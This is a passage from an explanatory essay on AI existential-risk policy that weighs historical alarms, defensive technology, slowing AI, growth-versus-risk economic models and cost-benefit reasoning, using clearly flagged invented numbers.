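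These results are strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. But people can worry about two problems much more easily than a parliament can debate two bills at once. Lennard and Stilgoe are mainly concerned with what lawmakers and companies do, which can't be determined from an online survey taken just after people have read five headlines.

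Swoboda and colleagues look more closely at institutions. They reconstruct an argument that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. A further premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

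Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on fake AI-generated content in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for AI ethics had grown or held steady, and organisations working on it were still receiving money. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so critics may want to check the examples themselves.

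Most of those examples are from 2024, and American policy has since changed. TVW reports that President Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and has chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine the most advanced models before release. Someone worried about distraction could point out that this leaves a check for extreme dangers while weakening state laws on everyday ones. But Trump's stated concern was winning a race with China, so there is little evidence here that warnings about extinction caused the change.

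### What happened to earlier alarms

People who call AI warnings fear-mongering often mention earlier disasters that never came. The forecasts failed for different reasons.

| Alarm | What people feared | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat shortage, 1898 | Too little fertiliser to feed wheat-eating countries by the 1930s | Harvests kept growing | Chemists learned to make fertiliser from air |
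| Mass famine, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people | New crop varieties, together with an exaggerated forecast |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer | The layer thinned, then began to recover | Governments restricted the chemicals and companies found substitutes |
| Year 2000 computer problem | Date errors would stop essential services | There were few serious failures | Programmers repaired the software |

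The ozone warning was correct. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. In 2009, scientists led by NASA calculated that without such restrictions, two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Sceptics observe that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs than the United States and Britain but suffered few serious failures. But those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs international suppliers had already made. Where repairs failed, people could be hurt. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The problem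 was real, but people who stockpiled supplies for the collapse of society greatly overestimated it.

The famine forecasts are the critics' best example. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any new emergency programmes. Farmers in India were already planting high-yielding wheat developed in Mexico by Norman Borlaug and his colleagues, and the country's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The technology was developed and adopted deliberately. The Mexican programme had begun in the 1940s to increase food production, and India's government had to import the seed and support the farmers who used it. Ehrlich also reportedly told a British audience that he would take even money on England not existing in the year 2000. That forecast was simply wrong and would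 have failed without any invention or treaty.

The chemist William Crookes gave a better warning in 1898. He told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that wheat growers would run short of nitrogen fertiliser, and urged chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical method in 1909, and a factory was using it by 1913. Chemists also had commercial reasons to look for such a method, so Crookes doesn't deserve all the credit. The process was also dual-use, and helped Germany make explosives during the First World War.

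Both sides can use this record because a successful warning tends to prevent the disaster it forecasts. Suppose each of 20 sound warnings concerns a disaster that has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody responds and a 5 per cent chance if people respond well (these numbers are invented). If people respond well to all 20, they should expect about one disaster, and the other 19 warnings will look like false alarms.

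Suppose somebody thinks a particular warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless, and the disaster does not happen. If people responded to the warning, the chance that it was sound falls only from 50 to about 49 per cent. If nobody responded, it falls to 33 per cent. A failed prediction is therefore much stronger evidence against a warning that people ignored than against one they acted on.

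Lists of past alarms also tend to leave out the warnings that came true. In 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to a hypothetical hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The following year Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people. Like the records of past wars, such lists can't include a case in which everyone died.

Current warnings about AI hacking are rather like the one about ozone, because researchers can measure what models do and defenders can see the damage. Predictions that a superintelligence will kill everyone are more like Ehrlich's, because they depend on long extrapolations and on assumptions about how people will respond. That is a reason to ask for better evidence, but Ehrlich's mistakes about food don't show that Hubinger is wrong about AI.

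### Warnings and defensive technology

Optimists about defensive technology think today's warnings repeat Ehrlich's error. He projected population growth but not the growth of harvests, and Buterin similarly objects that AI 2027 projects the attacker's abilities but not everyone else's. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are more readily available and less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose.

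Alarm can also discourage people from building defences if it persuades them that disaster is certain. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock recommended sending no food aid to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. If governments had followed that advice, many people might have died in India, where harvests were about to improve.

People who warn about AI reply that markets undersupply defences, so somebody has to persuade governments and companies to pay for them. A case from late 2026 supports their argument. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes reports that AI might soon be able to break the encryption that protects banks and governments. The US National Security Agency called recent, privately disclosed developments a significant threat to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Cloudflare and others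 then published an open letter urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, new encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

The codes were ready only because cryptographers had taken an earlier warning seriously and spent years designing protection against a machine that still doesn't exist. This strongly supports the view that a warning can lead to a useful defence, even when the threat comes from an unexpected source. Nobody can yet be certain that the new codes will withstand an AI that has broken the old ones. The letter was much more useful than a general prediction of doom because it included instructions on what particular organisations should install.

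General warnings of extinction seem less effective at moving the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns built on them have not produced sustained action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Such messages may suit a campaign to regulate AI, but public anxiety about jobs will not lead to funding for filters in schools or a stockpile of respirators.

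The debate over the ozone layer also included an early version of the argument that other technologies can make restraint unnecessary. In 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the American Interior Secretary, had suggested hats, sunglasses and sunscreen as an alternative to an international agreement to limit ozone-depleting chemicals. These would have partly protected the people who used them, but not crops or plankton. Governments restricted the chemicals instead. The warning led to substitutes mainly through these restrictions, which gave companies a reason to develop them.

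Many of the most prominent warnings in late 2026 likewise asked for limits on AI and said little about other defences. Coxon told reporters in November that only political action would slow the companies down. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned the same month that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and urged the industry to leave its default path. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. Optimists are right that such statements pay little attention to adaptation, but the people who made them worried chiefly about losing control of a superintelligent AI, the danger against which filters, vaccines and better codes offer the least assurance.

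## How to weigh defensive progress against AI hazards

News of a better vaccine or a safer browser doesn't show whether people are safer overall, because AI may have made attacks more common in the same year. A simple way to keep track of both is to split the danger into two parts:

yearly risk = (chance of a serious attempt) × (chance that defences fail).

A serious attempt is one, by a person or an AI, that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The table uses invented numbers, starting with a 2 per cent chance of a serious attempt each year and a 50 per cent chance that defences fail to stop it.

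| Case | Yearly risk | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Defences fail half the time | 1% | 18% |
| Defences fail a tenth of the time from the start | 0.2% | 4% |
| Defences improve to that level only after year five | 1%, then 0.2% | 8% |
| Defences fail a tenth of the time, but attempts are five times as likely | 1% | 18% |

At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the total risk is 18 per cent. A five-year delay in improving the defences doubles the risk from 4 to 8 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of that 8 per cent falls in the first five years, which is why the length of the adaptation buffer matters. In the last case, the defences become five times better but the risk does not fall.

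The two parts of the formula also affect each other. Strong defences may discourage attempts, while a more capable AI may make attempts more likely and more likely to succeed. A failure rate based on ordinary criminals would be a poor guide to an AI that had studied the defences.

### Attackers choose where to attack

Suppose a country stops 99 per cent of attacks in one domain, 95 per cent in another and 60 per cent in a third. If attackers chose domains at random, the country would stop about 85 per cent of all attacks. If attackers know which domain is weakest, they will choose it, and the country will stop only 60 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance of an attempted attack each year, the chance of at least one successful attack over 20 years is 6 per cent when attackers choose at random and 15 per cent when they choose the weakest domain.

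This affects how the country should spend its money.

| Improvement | Random attacks stopped | Attacks on the weakest domain stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% |
| Raise 95% to 99% | 86% | 60% |
| Raise 60% to 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Raise 60% to 95% | 96% | 95% |

Raising the share of attacks stopped in one domain from 95 to 99 per cent would be an impressive technical achievement, since it would stop four-fifths of the attacks that now get through there. But against an attacker who can choose which domain to attack, it achieves nothing until the weakest domain has caught up. After that, the country has to improve both of the domains at 95 per cent together.

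Which domain is weakest depends on how much damage an attack would do as well as how often attacks get through. Suppose a country's defences stop 95 per cent of attempts to release a pathogen that would kill 100 million people, and 60 per cent of attempts to cause a blackout that would kill 10,000. The expected number of deaths per attempt is 5 million for the pathogen and 4,000 for the blackout. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would choose the pathogen, even though the country defends against it better.

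In some domains, such as defence against a large nuclear attack, spending more money may add very little protection. A country would then do better to make attempts to cause harm less likely. When the harm depends on AI, that usually means putting controls on the AI.

### Measuring how well a society could cope

Nobody knows how likely a country's defences are to fail, so governments have to rely on indirect signs. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that researchers already use for natural disasters. It sorts the signs into three groups and illustrates them with two kinds of attack.

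| Group | What it covers | Attacks on software | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Dependence on digital services | Poor public health, crowding, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Ability to respond and recover straight after a shock | How quickly people install patches, number of security specialists | Emergency plans, trained medical staff, stockpiles |
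| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term efforts to reduce the risk | Training future specialists, building secure products | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, long-term health planning |

They tried the method on Australia, using public data, and identified several useful improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and better security practices in government. But they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what "enough" would be. Some of the data were out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. They also left out loss of control, since researchers have not yet worked out what would make a society able to deal with it.

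Another weakness is that many of these signs measure preparations instead of results. For biological risks, Gandhi and colleagues relied partly on the Global Health Security Index. Its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness, but both then had higher reported death rates from COVID-19 than many countries ranked far below them. A later analysis that accounted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths. The index therefore had some value, but a high score did not give any particular government good reason to feel safe.

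The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that current efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. Governments could learn more by measuring results. For example, they could track the share of hospitals that install a critical patch within two weeks. If that share rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the share still exposed falls from 40 to 10 per cent, which directly affects the chance that an attack succeeds. Governments could also run an unannounced exercise to measure how many days a health service takes to notice a simulated outbreak.

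### Combining defence with slowing AI and making it safer

In the formula, defensive technology lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while AI safety work mainly lowers the chance of an attempt. Slowing AI development delays attempts that require more capable models.

A hypothetical example with the same starting figures of 2 and 50 per cent can show how the three measures combine. In this example, better defences take five years to build and then fail a tenth of the time, safety work halves the chance of an attempt from the start, and slowing AI delays all attempts by five years while work on defences continues.

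| Measures | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Slowing AI | 14% |
| AI safety work | 10% |
| Better defences | 8% |
| Better defences and AI safety work | 4% |
| Better defences and slowing AI | 3% |
| All three | 1.5% |

The ranking depends entirely on the invented numbers, but more generally, slowing AI is worth much more if people use the time to build defences. Slowing AI by itself cuts the risk only from 18 to 14 per cent, and only because the 20 years end before the postponed attempts begin. When combined with better defences, it cuts the risk from 8 to 3 per cent, because the defences are ready when attempts begin.

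Slowing AI and building defences can also interfere with each other. If designing the defences required the postponed AI, they would still arrive five years after the danger. The risk over 20 years would then be 7 per cent, barely lower than with defences alone. How much a slowdown would hinder defenders therefore depends on which defences they need. Air filters, respirators and memory-safe programming languages require no new AI, whereas a vaccine for a difficult virus family might. Defence and AI safety work also compete for money and for scarce specialists, such as security engineers who could protect either a hospital or an AI company's models.

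Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much less confident in defence. They work at MIRI and favour building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and then halting that development at some point. They are pessimistic about investing heavily in defence while governments regulate AI lightly, because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to make than to defend against. In their judgement, the risks of misuse and loss of control are high under light regulation and low under a halt. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

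Their point about biological weapons is a good reason to make attempts less likely, but filters and vaccines still deserve attention because they would reduce the harm from any attempts that a halt failed to prevent.

### Whether faster progress could lower the total risk

Slowing technology down could also backfire. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2024), if humanity must pass through a dangerous stretch of technological development to reach safety, moving through it faster leaves fewer years in which something can go wrong. For example, at a risk of 1 per cent a year, a 20-year stretch carries a total risk of about 18 per cent, and a ten-year stretch about 10 per cent.

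Faster progress helps only if it eventually leads to safety. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Permanently freezing technology at today's level would not avoid this, because some dangerous technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that even returning the world to 1924 would mostly make people live through the last century's nuclear stand-offs again.

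Their reason to expect safety is that richer societies should be willing to pay more for it. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while their lives become more valuable in money terms. In the model, yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety. In their illustration α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, *x* halves, and the yearly risk changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it falls by half.

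A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety at first, so risk rises as technology advances. Later the planner gives up more and more, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

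*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares two earlier economic models of the choice between growth and safety. In Charles Jones's 2016 model, growth does no harm in itself but competes with safety for researchers. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a larger economy carries more risk in any given year, but faster growth can still be worthwhile because people start spending heavily on safety sooner.

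Faster progress reduces the total risk only if several assumptions hold. One is that money can buy effective protection, which in the formula means that β is greater than α. This is close to the premise that every means of catastrophe has a feasible defence, and the model can't be evidence for it because the model assumes it.

The danger must also come mainly from technologies that exist, and less from developing them. The effect of doubling the speed of progress without changing safety policy depends on how the yearly risk changes.

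| Effect of doubling the speed | Length of dangerous period | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 20 years | 1% | 18% |
| Yearly risk stays the same | 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Yearly risk doubles | 10 years | 2% | 18% |
| Yearly risk quadruples | 10 years | 4% | 34% |

If every new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly risk and leaves the total unchanged. A race between AI companies could raise the total risk if they skip tests to save time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed helps under a wider range of conditions when policy responds well, partly because some protection covers many dangers at once. For instance, monitoring sewage for new diseases helps against every risky biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

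Safety policy also has to respond to the danger. In one of their examples, technology speeds up but protective policies keep improving at their old pace, so the chance of long-term survival falls from a positive figure to zero. Real policy looks far from ideal. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about $100 million a year in 2020, although they think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulations and of work with several purposes.

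Wealth may not make governments cautious if they fear one another. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however much people consume. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if very capable AI runs the economy and its values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is dangerous, nobody may take protective measures. AI could therefore stop wealth from making people safer when they most need protection.

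The result concerns speeding up technology as a whole, including vaccines and disease monitoring. It gives little support to accelerating AI alone, and it doesn't count against slowing AI while other research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that favouring vaccines over tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. They also say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

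A pause is also different from permanent stagnation. At a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, catastrophe is certain in the very long run, but the chance of one within 1,000 years is less than 10 per cent. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the case for speed fails if today's risk is low and AI would raise it to a very high peak, and would rather spend a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. It would be the opposite error to assume that a halt is safe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* fairly argues that society would keep changing even if technology didn't, but it leaves open whether acceleration, selective development or a shutdown would be safest.

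In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between growing faster and being safer. That tradeoff may return if AI makes the economy grow many times faster than it ever has.

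### Whether defences encourage people to take more risks

Better defences could make governments and companies less careful with AI, and some of this would be reasonable. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model with some hacking ability may deserve less concern in a country that is meaningfully resilient to cyberattacks. But their trial couldn't establish whether Australia was resilient enough.

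An economic model shows how harmful such a mistake could be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a fixed chance of human extinction for each year of use. In his model, how long people should use the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Yearly chance of extinction | γ | Best length of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted |
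|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 or 2 | None | None | 0% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |

Suppose that a new defence halves the yearly risk from 2 to 1 per cent. In this model, people should then use an AI they would otherwise have left alone, which raises the total risk of extinction. They would still be better off by their own standards if the defence works. If it doesn't, and the true risk is still 2 per cent a year, false reassurance will have led them to accept a total risk of about 9 per cent where γ is 2 and 55 per cent where it is 1, instead of none.

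In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory seat belts and other safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled the benefit. Later research on seat-belt laws found that they did save lives and found little sign of such a response. But AI companies have more reason than drivers to respond to a new defence by taking more risks. A company can gain billions from an earlier release, while a driver gains hardly anything from driving more dangerously, and the company bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong.

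This argument gives good reason to test defences before relaxing any control on AI because of them, but little reason not to build them. An untested air filter still removes particles, and the false security comes from what people decide to do after installing it.

### Choosing when people disagree about the probabilities

Even without a reliable estimate of the danger from AI, governments can ask which measures would be worth their cost under both a high and a low estimate. The table assumes that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output, and that the chance of one is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. All the costs and effects are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

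| Measure | Cost | Everyday benefit | Cut in catastrophe risk | Net gain if the risk is 1% | Net gain if the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in public buildings | 100 | 150 | 20% | +250 | +52 |
| Preparing a way to halt AI | 5 | 0 | 10% | +95 | −4 |
| Halting advanced AI | 500 | 0 | 80% | +300 | −492 |

Cleaner air prevents enough ordinary infections to justify its cost, so people can support it without agreeing about AI. Many software repairs are also justified without considering AI, because criminals already attack hospitals. A halt would do much more good than harm on the high estimate and much more harm than good on the low one. With these numbers, the good and harm balance at a yearly risk of about 0.6 per cent. This makes the disagreement easier to handle, because people need only decide whether the risk is above or below that figure.

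The benefits lost by halting AI are hard to estimate, because advanced AI might lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. Jones finds that if γ is 2, rapid growth alone would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to about 5 per cent. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the figure would rise to 29 per cent. His calculation treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would object to that. He also leaves out the options of spending money on safety or waiting until AI is less dangerous. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the choice to pause first. In the version with code corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

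In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending a given level of risk would justify. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well it reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent would be worthwhile even if the benefits to future generations were ignored. Stanford's business school, where he teaches, puts 1 per cent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and reports that some of his scenarios justify spending over 20 per cent (Stanford GSB, 2026).

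Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent, which makes his figures for AI seem less strange. But the pandemic was visibly killing people, and governments knew that keeping people apart would slow it. Nobody can yet show how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI. If spending $100,000 per person removed only half of a 1 per cent risk, it would cost twice what the benefit was worth.

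A government that paid only for measures that succeed on every estimate would also have a lopsided programme. It would buy filters and software repairs, which are useful every day, but do very little about loss of control, because protection against that has few everyday uses. Preparing a way to halt AI is the hardest case. Like ordinary insurance, in the example it loses $4 billion a year if the danger is small and gains $95 billion if it is large. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want this ability, since it could also help against terrorism and international instability. The figures leave out the danger that a government would use the same controls to keep powerful AI for itself, and a serious chance of that could make the expected loss much larger.
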